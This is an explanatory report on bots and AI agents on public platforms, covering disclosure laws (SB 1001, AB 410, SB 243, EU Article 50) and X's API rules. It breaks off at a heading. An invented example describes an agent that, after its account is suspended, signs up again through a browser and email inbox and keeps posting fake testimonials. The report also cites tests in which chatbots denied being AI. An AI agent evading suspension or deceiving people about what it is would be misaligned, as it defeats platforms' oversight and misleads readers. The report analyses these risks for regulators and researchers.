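# Detecting, suspending and halting bots and AI agents on public platforms

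## Bots, AI agents and the points where they can be stopped

A bot is an online account whose actions come entirely or almost entirely from software. A platform is the website or service where the account acts, such as X, Reddit or Wikipedia. Bots post weather warnings and football scores, but they also send spam and pose as people. For years, platforms have required labels, restricted programs' access, searched for bots that pass as human and suspended accounts in bulk. Lawmakers have also imposed duties, and courts have issued orders.

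AI agents are newer than bots. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Unlike a bot, which is an account, an agent is a program that can run one account, forty accounts, or one account plus an email inbox and a payment card. Platforms built most of their methods around accounts, but an agent can keep running after it loses any account it uses.

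### Scripts, agents and people who use software

The simplest bots run on a script. For example, a script might fetch the tide table for one harbour and post it every morning, and anyone who reads the code can work out what the account will do next month. If the platform changes its interface, the script stops working until someone repairs it. *OntoLogX* (2025), a paper on extracting information from security logs, contrasts such scripts, which follow rigid workflows, with agents, which adjust to what they encounter. A language model on its own only answers prompts. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools such as browsers, files, code and outside services, which lets them take actions as well as describe them. Perez also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from systems that need a person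 to approve each proposed action to systems that run continuously and that a person can only override.

Someone who drafts a post with a chatbot and then publishes it is not running a bot, and neither is someone who loads a week of posts into a scheduling tool, because a person decided on each post. Researchers use the term cyborgs for accounts that fall between these cases and the tide-table script, being partly human and partly automated. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, asked whether a news organisation whose account posts automatically, with occasional human oversight, is a cyborg or a bot, and found no agreement on how much automation makes an account a bot. The literature still has not settled the question. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, lists definitions that range from any automated account on a social network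 to hijacked accounts used for malicious purposes. The "nearly all" in the definition above is also imprecise, and statutes draw the line differently.

### One post, from operator to reader

An invented example shows where an agent can be controlled. Ines sells refurbished coffee grinders online. She rents a small server, installs a free AI agent program on it, names the agent Burr and gives it a single standing instruction to get people who make coffee at home talking about the shop. She is the operator, the person or organisation that starts a bot or agent and can change or stop it.

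Ines also gives Burr several credentials, which are keys, tokens or signatures that prove to a service which program or account is making a request. One lets Burr use a commercial AI model, another lets it post from a platform account, and a third gives it access to the shop's email inbox. Software like this is easy to get. OpenClaw, an open-source example, runs as a single process on the owner's machine or a server and connects a model of the owner's choice to Discord, Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp and other services at once.

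At nine in the morning, a timer on the server starts Burr's program. The program collects the standing instruction, its notes from earlier days and some new posts about coffee. It gets the posts through the platform's API, the official interface that a program, identified by a key, uses to read from or post to a platform. It then sends all of this to the model provider, the company whose servers run the AI model that an agent calls.

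The model returns a structured request to publish a given reply under a given post, and the program carries it out. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes this loop in real software. The model never interacts with the platform directly. In Perez's words, a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more". Burr's program calls the platform's API with the account's token, and the platform checks the token and publishes the reply. A man shopping for a grinder then reads a recommendation from a customer who doesn't exist: "Bought a refurbished one from these people last year, still going strong."

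Six parties or objects stood between the instruction and that sentence, and someone could have intervened at each.

| Point in the chain | Who can intervene | What they can see | What the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ines | The instruction, the program, its notes, every credential she issued | All of it, if she knows everything the agent has started |
| Model provider | The company that runs the model | Text going into and out of the model, the time, the paying account | New output from that model for that account; the program keeps running |
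| Hosting computer | The company that rents out the server | A running machine, its network traffic, the customer's billing details | The program on that machine; Ines can start a copy elsewhere |
| Credential | Ines, or the service that issued it | Which key a program used, and when | Whatever relies on that key |
| Platform account | The platform | Posts, their timing, sign-up details, network addresses | Activity from that account on that platform |
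| Reader | The man looking for a grinder | The reply and the profile behind it | Burr's posts on his own screen, if he blocks the account; a report may prompt the platform to act |

Only Ines sees the whole chain. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform sees what the agent does but cannot tell from its own records which model provider is behind it, let alone which customer. The provider has logs tied to a customer's account but does not see what the agent does in the outside world. So Burr's platform has a suspiciously warm reply and a hosting company's network address, while the provider has a request to write about grinders among an enormous number of other requests that day.

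Credentials only partly help to trace an agent's activity. One common credential, the OAuth token, lets a program act through someone's account without that person's password. Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that such a token cannot link an agent's activity on one service to its activity on another, or link a sub-agent (a helper that an agent launches to do part of a job) to the agent that launched it.

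The model provider's row in the table also doesn't always apply. If Ines downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs them on her own hardware, no provider can cut her off. But control over the best-known products is concentrated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

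### The range of measures

The mildest measure is to label the account as automated. X tells anyone who runs a bot through its API to state what the account is and who is responsible for it. A label informs readers but does not restrict the software. It also tends to depend on the operator's honesty. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

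A rate limit caps how many actions an account or program may take in a given period. It makes a business that depends on sending ten thousand messages a day unworkable, but it doesn't stop Burr, whose single false testimonial fits under any cap. Platforms can also reduce an account's reach without closing it. X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists removing a post from search results and recommendations, and placing an account in a temporary read-only mode.

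Human-verification tests require something that software supposedly cannot supply, or cannot supply cheaply, such as the answer to a visual puzzle or a code sent to a phone. X may lock an account until its owner confirms a phone number or email address. These tests cover only the moment when they are taken, so a bot's operator can enter the code herself and the bot can then carry on.

A platform suspends an account by disabling it, temporarily or permanently. The suspension applies only on that platform, and on some services only to part of it. On Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, moderators can "limit" an account so that only its followers see it, but other servers do not automatically apply the same limit, according to Mastodon's documentation.

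Revocation means cancelling a credential so that whatever relies on it loses access. When a platform revokes a developer's API access, every account that the developer's program was running through that access stops posting at once, so revocation is broader than suspending the accounts one by one. However, an agent that can operate a web browser can still use the ordinary website as a person would. X's *Automation rules* (2026) forbid this and threaten permanent suspension for it, but they do not disable the browser on Ines's server.

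The model provider can also cut off its customer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, records that Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate an organisation's access for breaking its usage policy. An agent without a model makes no new decisions, but operators can prepare for losing access, usually because they expect outages. According to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, the documentation for a program called Hermes Agent, an operator can list backup models. When one provider refuses the login, the program immediately switches to another provider or to a model on the operator's own machine and keeps the conversation intact. Some of an agent's work doesn't need a model. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains how to run ordinary commands on a timer without calling a model, so an agent like Burr could keep publishing replies that it had written the week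 before.

A halt goes further than any of these, because it stops the agent's software and everything it has started, not just one of its accounts. This is difficult because the agent may have started timers, sub-agents, copies on other machines and orders already on their way. Restarting the server may not be enough. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its scheduled jobs in a database so that they survive a restart. Perez identifies six points where someone can interrupt a running agent, including the processors and the power supply, and concludes that acting at only one of them leaves some of the activity running or able to resume. A halt therefore takes several steps, and their order matters. Even a complete halt does not recall messages the agent has already sent.

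### What happens after the platform closes the account

Suppose the platform suspends Burr's account at 2 p.m. Nothing changes on the server. At 3 p.m. the timer starts the program, which tries to post and gets an error from the platform's API.

A scripted bot would record the error and try again at four, and at five, until somebody noticed. Burr's program passes the error to the model, as it does with every result, along with the standing instruction to get people talking about the shop. A plausible next output is a request to open the platform's sign-up page. Burr has a browser and access to the shop's inbox, so it can fill in the form, read the confirmation email and follow the link. By twenty past three, Burr is introducing itself to the coffee enthusiasts from a second account. It still has its notes on which replies drew attention, because they were stored on Ines's server, which the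 suspension didn't affect.

This sequence can happen without Burr or Ines wishing to evade the platform. An obstacle came up and the goal stayed in place. The outcome is not certain, since the model might report the suspension to Ines and wait, Ines might have withheld the browser, or the platform might recognise the inbox or the network address and refuse the registration. The first two possibilities depend on how Ines and the model's developer set things up, which the platform doesn't control. The platform controls only the third, which again requires it to recognise accounts one at a time.

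People who run scripted bots also come back after suspensions, but they have to decide to return and then do the work or pay for it. An AI agent can return without its operator doing anything at the time.

### Automated, against the rules, and whose?

Disputes about bots often confuse three questions: whether software is running an account, whether the account is breaking a rule, and who is responsible for it. Answering one generally doesn't answer the others. In Burr's case, software is running the account, the account is breaking a rule, and Ines is responsible for it.

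Many automated accounts break no rules. X's *Developer Agreement* permits scheduled posts of news, weather or quotations, and X gives the example of separate accounts that announce when the Hubble Space Telescope is passing over different cities. Many rule-breakers are people rather than bots. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a research review, does not count human spammers and trolls as bots, however malicious they are, and holds that network administrators should let benign bots through. Even a flawless bot detector would therefore not tell a platform which accounts to suspend. Suspending a harmless tide-table bot is a bad decision even though the bot was correctly identified, so it is a different error from the false positive of judging a human account to be a bot.

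Responsibility is the hardest to determine from what is visible on the platform. X holds account owners responsible for what the applications they authorise do, but this doesn't reveal who the owner is. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, describes the "thin" problem of AI identity as finding which human answers for what the agents did, however many agents there were. The "thick" problem concerns holding an agent itself liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites two models of accountability from the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who would either tie each agent to a legally responsible human or give the agent legal personhood, with assets to pay judgments. They also observe that the registration and identity systems agents would need are missing. A platform can manage for a while without knowing who is responsible, since it can suspend an account without identifying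 its owner. Someone who wants to halt the software itself usually needs to find the operator, the only person likely to know where it is running and what it has started.

Lawmakers first write rules into statutes, and platforms write them into their terms of use. Platforms then look for accounts that hide their automation, suspend those that break the rules and publish figures on how many they removed. If suspension doesn't keep an operator off the platform, someone has to find out who is running the software, and identifiers and credentials made for agents could shorten that search. Courts and governments can direct orders at that person or at the companies involved in supplying or running the software, and the last step is to stop the software itself.

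## Laws that require bots to disclose themselves

California was the first American state to require some bots to disclose that they are bots. Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill, SB 1001, in February 2018. By then Russian agents had used fake and automated accounts around the 2016 presidential election, and *The New York Times* had described Devumi, a company that sold Twitter followers from a stock of about 3.5 million automated accounts. The governor signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 July 2019 as sections 17940 to 17943 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The prohibition has several conditions, and whoever brings a case has to prove all of them.

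### What SB 1001 prohibits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), as enacted, applies to any person who uses a bot, and defines "person" to include companies, associations and government bodies. A bot is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of what it does or posts is "not the result of a person". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco, reads this as leaving out holiday auto-replies and scheduled tweets. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), written for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (ABTL), trial lawyer Richard Schwartz points out that nobody yet knows what "substantially all" or "the result of a person" means.

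The phrase "the result of a person" is hard to apply to AI agents. Everything that Burr, the coffee-grinder agent, publishes results in some sense from Ines's instruction. But a court would presumably ask whether a person decided on the particular post, because if a general instruction were enough, no account would ever count as a bot.

For the law to apply, the bot must also communicate or interact with someone in California on a public-facing website or app. In *I Am Robot* (2019), the law firm Perkins Coie warned businesses that they often cannot tell where the person interacting with the bot is.

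The remaining conditions concern the intent of the bot's user. The user must intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The deception must be meant to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

So hiding that an account is a bot is not enough to break the law. Suppose Burr poses as a coffee enthusiast and writes, truthfully, that a certain shop sells refurbished grinders with a one-year guarantee. The post misleads readers only about who is talking to them, so on a literal reading Ines has not broken the law. Burr's story about a grinder "still going strong" after a year does deceive readers about content, because the purchase never happened. Schwartz gives the example of an account that posts alerts about California Highway Patrol activity. Its owner could legally pass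 it off as human, because the alerts aren't meant to sell anything or win votes. Even the followers that Devumi sold fit the law's wording poorly, because a follow has hardly any content to be deceptive about.

Companies' lawyers have tended to read the law more broadly than this. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, report a general view that the sales condition covers any customer-service bot. That view makes sense as advice, since labeling a bot is a small burden for a bank's help desk, but it overlooks the statute's requirement of deception about content.

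Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot escapes liability, provided the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. Earlier versions of the bill required larger or contrasting type in text and at least four seconds on screen in video, but legislators cut these requirements. Schwartz thinks the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably be enough. Disclosure protects the user only against liability under this statute. Fraudulent sales talk remains unlawful under other laws with or without a label, according to an Assembly analysis in CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), a news organisation's record of the bill's versions and votes.

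### The threshold of 10 million users

The text of SB 1001 does not support the claim, often made in summaries, that the law covers only bots on platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States. EFF made this claim after the bill was signed. The text also does not support Schwartz, who told trial lawyers that the law does not apply to bots on retail websites.

The threshold appears only in the definition of "online platform". Outside that definition, the statute uses the term once, in a clause providing that the chapter imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts and internet service providers. The prohibition uses only the word "online", which covers public-facing sites and apps of any size. Perkins Coie also read the threshold as applying to the exemption for service providers, not the ban.

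The drafting history supports this reading. The California Legislature's June 2018 version defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform" and set no minimum size for platforms. On 24 August, legislators added the 10 million figure to the definition of a platform and, in the same amendment, struck "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot. If they had kept those words, the threshold would have limited the ban to large sites. Instead, the ban covers an undisclosed sales bot even on a woodworking forum with 4,000 members, if the bot meets the other conditions.

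The threshold is left over from an early version of the bill, which set it at 50 million. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) explains that it was meant to limit the bill's duties on platforms to larger operations. Legislators had removed those duties by August, but they restored a threshold.

### Who can enforce it, and who has

SB 1001 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. A prosecutor has to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, an older California statute that treats any unlawful business practice as unfair competition. That law lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 per violation and court orders against the practice, according to Perkins Coie. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says district attorneys, some county and city lawyers, and anyone who has lost money or property through the practice can also sue under it.

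SB 1001 doesn't expressly let deceived buyers sue, and Schwartz doubts that a judge would infer that right. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court looked for signs that the legislature had meant to allow private suits, and the history of SB 1001 contains none. Its only mention of enforcement is an estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz takes to be less than the cost of one full-time lawyer for a year. He suggests that misled consumers sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation, or under general consumer-protection statutes, where a breach of SB 1001 might strengthen the claim.

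Voters have a weaker claim, because someone whom a bot has persuaded not to vote for a candidate has lost no money and would struggle to prove any damage. The Unfair Competition Law also concerns business practices, and a volunteer who runs an undisclosed bot for a candidate may not be conducting a business. The half of the prohibition that covers elections may therefore have no penalty that anyone can apply.

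No enforcement action under SB 1001 has come to light in the seven years since it took effect. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) and California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) both analyze a bill to strengthen the law, and neither mentions a lawsuit, settlement or fine, although a past case would have been an obvious thing to cite. The absence of cases doesn't prove that the law had no effect, because prosecutors may have sent private warnings and some businesses surely added labels to comply.

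Cases are probably rare partly because people who don't notice a bot have no reason to complain. A prosecutor who finds a hidden bot must also prove two kinds of intent by its user. Knowingly deceiving people about the content of a sales message already breaks other laws, so a prosecutor who can prove it has little need for California's SB 1001. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that undisclosed bots may give rise to claims under general consumer-protection statutes even in states with no bot law. New Jersey has a law similar to the commercial half of SB 1001.

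### The 72-hour clause

Hertzberg's original bill would have required much more of platforms. They would have had to give users a way to report bots suspected of breaking the law, then investigate each report and decide whether to label the bot, remove it or do neither. A response within 72 hours would have counted as prompt. Platforms would also have had to send the Attorney General bimonthly reports on the notices they received and how they responded, but a May amendment required these reports only on request.

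The early bill was also broader. The version that followed the April hearing defined a bot as an account "either automated or designed to mimic" a natural person's, which would have included a parody account that a human ran by hand. It prohibited using a bot with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, and it presumed that intent whenever the user had not disclosed the bot, which in practice came close to requiring a label on every bot.

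EFF's *SB 1001 (B.O.T. Act of 2018)* (2018), a letter to Hertzberg dated 21 May 2018, objected to the 72-hour clause because platforms would make mistakes and other people would exploit them. A platform often cannot tell whether an account belongs to a bot, a human or what EFF called a "centaur", a human and a machine working together. It can guess from network addresses, mouse movements or the timing of keystrokes, but those clues also make people who use privacy tools and disabled people who dictate their text look like bots. Organised groups had already learned to use platforms' reporting systems to silence opponents, and they would have used this one too.

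After the bill passed, EFF also argued that platforms would have had an incentive to take down every reported account, because doing so would have met their legal obligations at once, while careful review would have taken staff and time. EFF accepted that a bot label reveals nothing about an account's owner, but saw a danger to anonymity because a person whose account was wrongly labelled or removed might have had to prove their identity to contest the label or recover the account.

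The California Chamber of Commerce, the Internet Association and six other business groups also objected to the bill, calling its requirements burdensome and saying they would fail to stop bad actors. On 21 June 2018 the Assembly's amendments removed the reporting system, the 72-hour decision and the reports to the Attorney General. They also added the double deception requirement and limited the bill to sales and votes. The Senate's final floor analysis still quotes the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Kids Action, praising the bill because it "allows users to report these unlabeled bots", although the amendments had removed the reporting system.

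EFF's objections were sound. The bill gave platforms a strong incentive to remove accounts before investigating them, and it did not penalise false reports. But the amendment removed the whole mechanism, when a narrower one might have answered much of the criticism, for instance a duty to respond to reports, with a right of appeal and no presumption in favour of removal. The remaining duty falls only on the person using the bot, who in the cases that matter is the person hiding it. The man who reads Burr's false testimonial can still report it under whatever rules the platform has, but the law does not oblige the platform to investigate. The amendment also removed the only part of the bill that would have produced figures. Reports from each large platform could have shown by now how many suspected bots users had flagged and what happened to them.

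### AB 410 and the attempt at repair

In February 2025 Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which kept the 2018 prohibition and added a second duty without its tests of intent. AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) reproduces the final version, which covered anyone who "uses a bot to autonomously communicate with another". They would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone, answered truthfully if anyone then asked, and did not try to mislead people about what it was. The Attorney General and local prosecutors could have sought an injunction or a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

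That penalty is less than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, but it would have been much easier to impose. A prosecutor would have needed to show only that the account met the definition of a bot and had not disclosed that it was one. The prosecutor would not have had to prove that anyone meant to deceive, that the message was false or that money or votes were at stake.

The duty to answer truthfully addressed the problem that an agent can be correctly labelled as AI on its profile and still deny it in conversation, which scripted bots seldom did. Both committees cited tests by the magazine *WIRED*. In one, a customer-service voice bot from the company Bland AI readily agreed to let a patient think it was human. In another, a Meta chatbot with the persona of a chef answered "I'm the real deal, baby!" when asked whether it was an AI, even though a notice elsewhere on the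 screen identified it as one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought an opening disclosure was simple to program, and expected adversarial testing before release to ensure that a bot did not later contradict it.

AB 410 also changed the definition of a bot. It covered an account or application "that a reasonable person could believe is a human being" and whose actions or posts were substantially all the outputs of generative AI. This excluded obvious cartoon characters in video games, and the word "autonomously" was meant to exclude bots with some human oversight. But the new definition would have replaced the old one for the whole chapter, including the 2018 prohibition. A simple script that posted the same fake testimonial ten thousand times would no longer have counted as a bot under California law, because generative AI had not produced its posts.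 Earlier drafts had avoided this by covering accounts whose posts were either not the result of a human being or the result of generative AI. The privacy group Oakland Privacy objected that listing AI output separately from posts "not the result of a person" seemed to imply that an AI might be a person. When the drafters fixed this, they dropped scripted bots altogether, perhaps unintentionally.

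The bill had little organised opposition. Microsoft and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported it, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13–0. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file, where bills with a cost to the state wait for a decision, and held it there on 29 August 2025. The fiscal analysis in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) had listed unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, at roughly $10,500 for an eight-hour court day, although the Department of Justice expected no significant cost of its own. It is unclear whether the committee held the bill because of its cost. The bill's record shows no later action, and the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, when unfinished bills lapse. The 2018 wording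 of California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* remained in place.

### The free-speech dispute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against laws that restrict or compel speech. A duty to say "I am a bot" compels speech, and EFF argued in 2018 that the broad version of SB 1001 would fail even intermediate scrutiny. To pass that standard, a law must not depend on the content of speech, must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and must leave speakers other ways to communicate their message.

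EFF reasoned that a bot is often a person's speech passed through a program, and courts have long treated computer code as a form of expression. Its examples were bots that tweet poetry, political material or satire, including one built to lure argumentative people into arguing with a machine. A label would ruin that joke, as well as any artwork that depends on viewers not knowing whether a person made it, and the artist would have no other way to convey the same message. EFF said that preventing election fraud doesn't give the state a reason to make artists explain themselves.

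In 2025, Oakland Privacy was willing to see the 2018 law extended to more kinds of deception, but not to every bot. One of its members had built a bot that posted to Twitter whenever surveillance technology appeared on a Bay Area council's agenda. That bot disclosed that it was automated, but the group expected that whistleblowers would eventually use bots and might need to stay hidden.

In its reply, the Assembly committee first asks whose speech a bot's output is. It quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares an AI's claim to free-speech rights with a toaster's but adds that limits on AI speech may still violate people's rights. A script's output is its programmer's speech because the script can only deliver what the programmer wrote, whereas a language model produces sentences that nobody chose in advance. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in her concurring opinion in *Moody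 v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies' right to moderate content, that such technology may weaken the link between what a system does and any person's right to speak. Sunstein goes further and argues that the First Amendment allows the government to stop an AI that is operating on its own.

The committee also argued that disclosure is a light burden. A federal appeals court said in 2018 that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements because they generally restrict speech less than the alternatives do. AB 410 placed no limits on what a bot talked about, as long as it told people it was a bot. In the committee's view, the state has an interest in letting people know whether they are dealing with a human in almost any setting where they might be mistaken.

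The two sides were partly arguing about different software. EFF's best examples are scripts and art projects whose makers had a message in mind, and for those makers a compelled label is a real burden. It is much harder to call Burr's sentence about the grinder Ines's self-expression, because she told Burr to get people talking and never saw the sentence. But the committee conceded that the distinction is not always clear, quoting Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who observe that a person may carefully shape a model to express personal views and that identifying such cases would require close attention to the facts of each one. An operator who writes forty pages of instructions on an agent's opinions has a better claim to self-expression than Ines does.

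SB 1001 as enacted is constitutionally safer because it covers so little. The state has wide latitude to regulate fraudulent sales talk. The law's election provisions are more vulnerable because political speech gets the strongest protection. The Assembly's 2018 analysis, in CalMatters' record, called regulating political speech "precarious" but judged that the narrowed bill had a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. There is no reported case under the statute, so these arguments remain untested for bot disclosure.

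### Three invented accounts

If Burr's reader is in Sacramento, the difficulty is proving intent. Burr is an unlabeled automated account that lied to sell a grinder, but the statute requires intent on the part of the person, not the software. Ines did not tell Burr to pose as a customer. If she never read its posts, she can say she didn't intend to mislead anyone, and a prosecutor would need messages, logs or complaints to show otherwise. Her position is much weaker if she read the false testimonial on Monday and left the agent running on Tuesday. This problem barely arises with a scripted bot, because someone had to type the lie into the script. AB 410 would have made Ines liable regardless of her intent, because Burr could pass for human and did not disclose that it was a bot.

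Suppose Osei, a retired engineer, sets an agent to write articles about bridges for an online encyclopedia, through an account named Lintel that looks like any other volunteer's. Lintel writes sixty articles in a week, some with invented references. Readers are misled about the author and, where the references are false, about the content. SB 1001 does not apply, however much work Lintel makes for the volunteers who check articles, because nothing is for sale and no election is involved. It would apply if Osei used Lintel to plant false praise of a product he sells, or false claims about a candidate before a vote. AB 410 would have covered Lintel's replies to other editors, which are plainly communication with another person. It is less certain whether publishing an article counts as communicating with each of its readers.

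Marta's account is the hardest to classify. She is campaigning for a bus-lane measure on the local ballot and writes ten posts a day under her own name, while an agent adds forty replies. The agent produces 80 per cent of the posts, which is probably not "substantially all". But if it also gives out 400 likes a day, it accounts for 440 of the account's 450 actions, or about 98 per cent. The statute refers to "actions or posts" and does not specify which to count, so the same account is a bot by one count and a human's account by the other. Schwartz raises a similar doubt about customer-service accounts where an employee takes over from the software partway through a conversation. AB 410 kept the phrase "substantially all", so an operator can stay outside either definition by writing a few posts by hand each day.

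### SB 243 and Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In 2025, California passed SB 243, a disclosure law for companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human, the company offering it must give a clear notice that it is not. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written while SB 243 was still a bill, describes extra duties toward users the company knows are minors, including reminding them every three hours to take a break.

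National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) highlights the private right of action, which earlier bot laws lacked. Anyone injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a prosecutor to act, and can seek an injunction and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A companion chatbot company is also much easier to find than the operator of a hidden account, because its users know which app they opened.

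SB 243 almost certainly doesn't cover Burr, Lintel or Marta's agent, because they approach strangers on other people's websites and nobody has signed up for a relationship with them. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operations. Crowell & Moring warned that the bill could still cover a business assistant if people could also use it for companionship, so the law might cover a shop's chatty assistant but not its covert sales agent.

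Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. A provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. This may be a different company from the one that runs the underlying model. The duty does not apply where the system's artificial nature would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Otherwise, it applies whether or not the system is meant to deceive, says anything false, or tries to sell something or influence a vote. It also covers systems released under an open-source licence.

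Article 50 would treat the three accounts differently from SB 1001, assuming that they had readers in Europe. The proportion of Marta's posts that came from software would not matter, because the duty applies to the system rather than the account. Her agent talks directly to people, and so does Burr. In both cases, it is hard to decide who the provider is. The developer of a general-purpose agent program may say that it never intended the program for chatting with strangers, while Ines and Marta may say that they only installed it. On one reading, Ines or Marta becomes a provider by assembling an agent and putting it into service for her own use, but a regulator or a court will have to settle that.

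A separate paragraph that matters for Lintel requires anyone who uses AI to generate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is artificial, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An article on whether a bridge is safe might qualify. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so the requirement may not apply to Osei, who writes about bridges as a hobby. Another paragraph requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable way, which could help an encyclopedia detect such articles if the mark survived copying and editing.

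National authorities can fine providers and deployers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for four months and SB 243 for eleven, too short a time to compare their results with those of SB 1001.

SB 243 and Article 50 place duties on platforms that offer their own chatbots, but neither restores the platform duties that California cut in June 2018. A platform that only hosts someone else's undisclosed agent does not have to investigate a reader's report, label the account or remove it, so whether it does depends on its own rules.

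## Platform rules on bot registration, labels and API access

Platforms can forbid conduct in their terms of use that the law allows. California lets the bot Burr pose as a coffee lover as long as its sales claims are true, but X does not. X's *Developer Policy* forbids anyone who runs a bot through the API from misleading people about whether the account is a bot, even if the bot sells nothing and tells no other lies. X can also act without proving intent to a judge. It must first detect the bot, which is easiest when the bot uses the API, because every request then carries a key that X issued to a particular developer.

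### X's rules, from registration to price

A developer who wants an API key from X applies for an account and describes in writing what the program will do. The description is binding, and any substantial change needs X's approval. If Ines signed Burr up as a tool for announcing new stock and then let it reply to strangers, X could cut off her access without deciding whether any of the replies were spam. She may register only one application per purpose, plus test versions, so she can't spread the same activity over several keys. X also requires a verified phone number from developers who subscribe, and may audit them once a year.

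Readers learn much less about the operator than X does. According to X's guide for developers, a bot's profile must carry an "Automated" label, name the operator in its biography, and link to an account that a person manages. X's *About automated account labels* explains that turning on the label links the bot to that account and publicly shows who runs the bot. The link gives readers somewhere to complain, but it doesn't guarantee them a legal name, because X requires only that a person run the linked account, and many people use pseudonyms.

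It is unclear how seriously X takes the label. The developer guide requires it, but an X help page still describes it as "currently in testing". According to Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots*, the label was optional when the company, then called Twitter, introduced it, and the company said it would rely on users' reports rather than audit the accounts that adopted it. If X still works that way, the label mostly identifies operators who were not trying to hide.

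Labeling is also a problem for accounts shared by a person and an agent. For example, a user named Marta might write ten posts a day herself and have an agent write forty replies. X tells readers that a labeled account is not human-run, which would be false of hers, but without the label they will assume she wrote the replies too. She would do better to give the agent its own account and link it to hers.

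X restricts replies more than ordinary posts, since a reply can reach people who never chose to follow the bot. The recipient must first have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it. Following the account or using a keyword that the bot searches for doesn't count. The bot may send one reply per interaction and must stop when someone opts out. If AI writes the replies, the bot also needs X's "prior written and explicit approval" to run, and even an approved bot may not impersonate a human. The rules, updated in April 2026, contain no criteria for approval and no deadline for an answer. X bans all automated likes, so the 400 likes a day from Marta's agent would break its rules regardless of how a court might count her posts.

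These controls work only on bots that use the API. A program that operates the website directly sends no developer key, so X has no statement of purpose to hold it to and no application to switch off. That is presumably why X threatens permanent suspension for scripting the website, whereas a developer who exceeds a rate limit usually only has to wait.

According to X's *Rate Limits*, most limits run for 15 minutes, and once a program has used its allowance, the API rejects further requests until the period ends. X's pages give different allowances for posting. Its guide to managing posts gives 200 requests per user every 15 minutes, and also a limit of 300 posts and reposts every three hours. A table on X's site, which Czuryszkiewicz (2026) consulted in May, gives 100 per user every 15 minutes and 10,000 a day for a whole application. Even 300 every three hours comes to 2,400 a day, far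 more than Burr needs.

Charges may now discourage bulk posting more than rate limits do. In February 2026 X began charging per request and ended free access for everything except "for-good public utility apps", according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). A post now costs 1.5 cents, or 20 cents if it contains a link, according to X's price list. Running the tide-table bot would cost about $5.50 a year, or $73 if every post linked to the harbour's website, while a spammer would pay $2,000 to publish 10,000 links. The cheapest flat-rate plan had cost $200, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). Small projects can therefore pay less than before, but hobbyists who used to pay nothing now face a charge.

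### January 2026: cutting off apps that paid for posts

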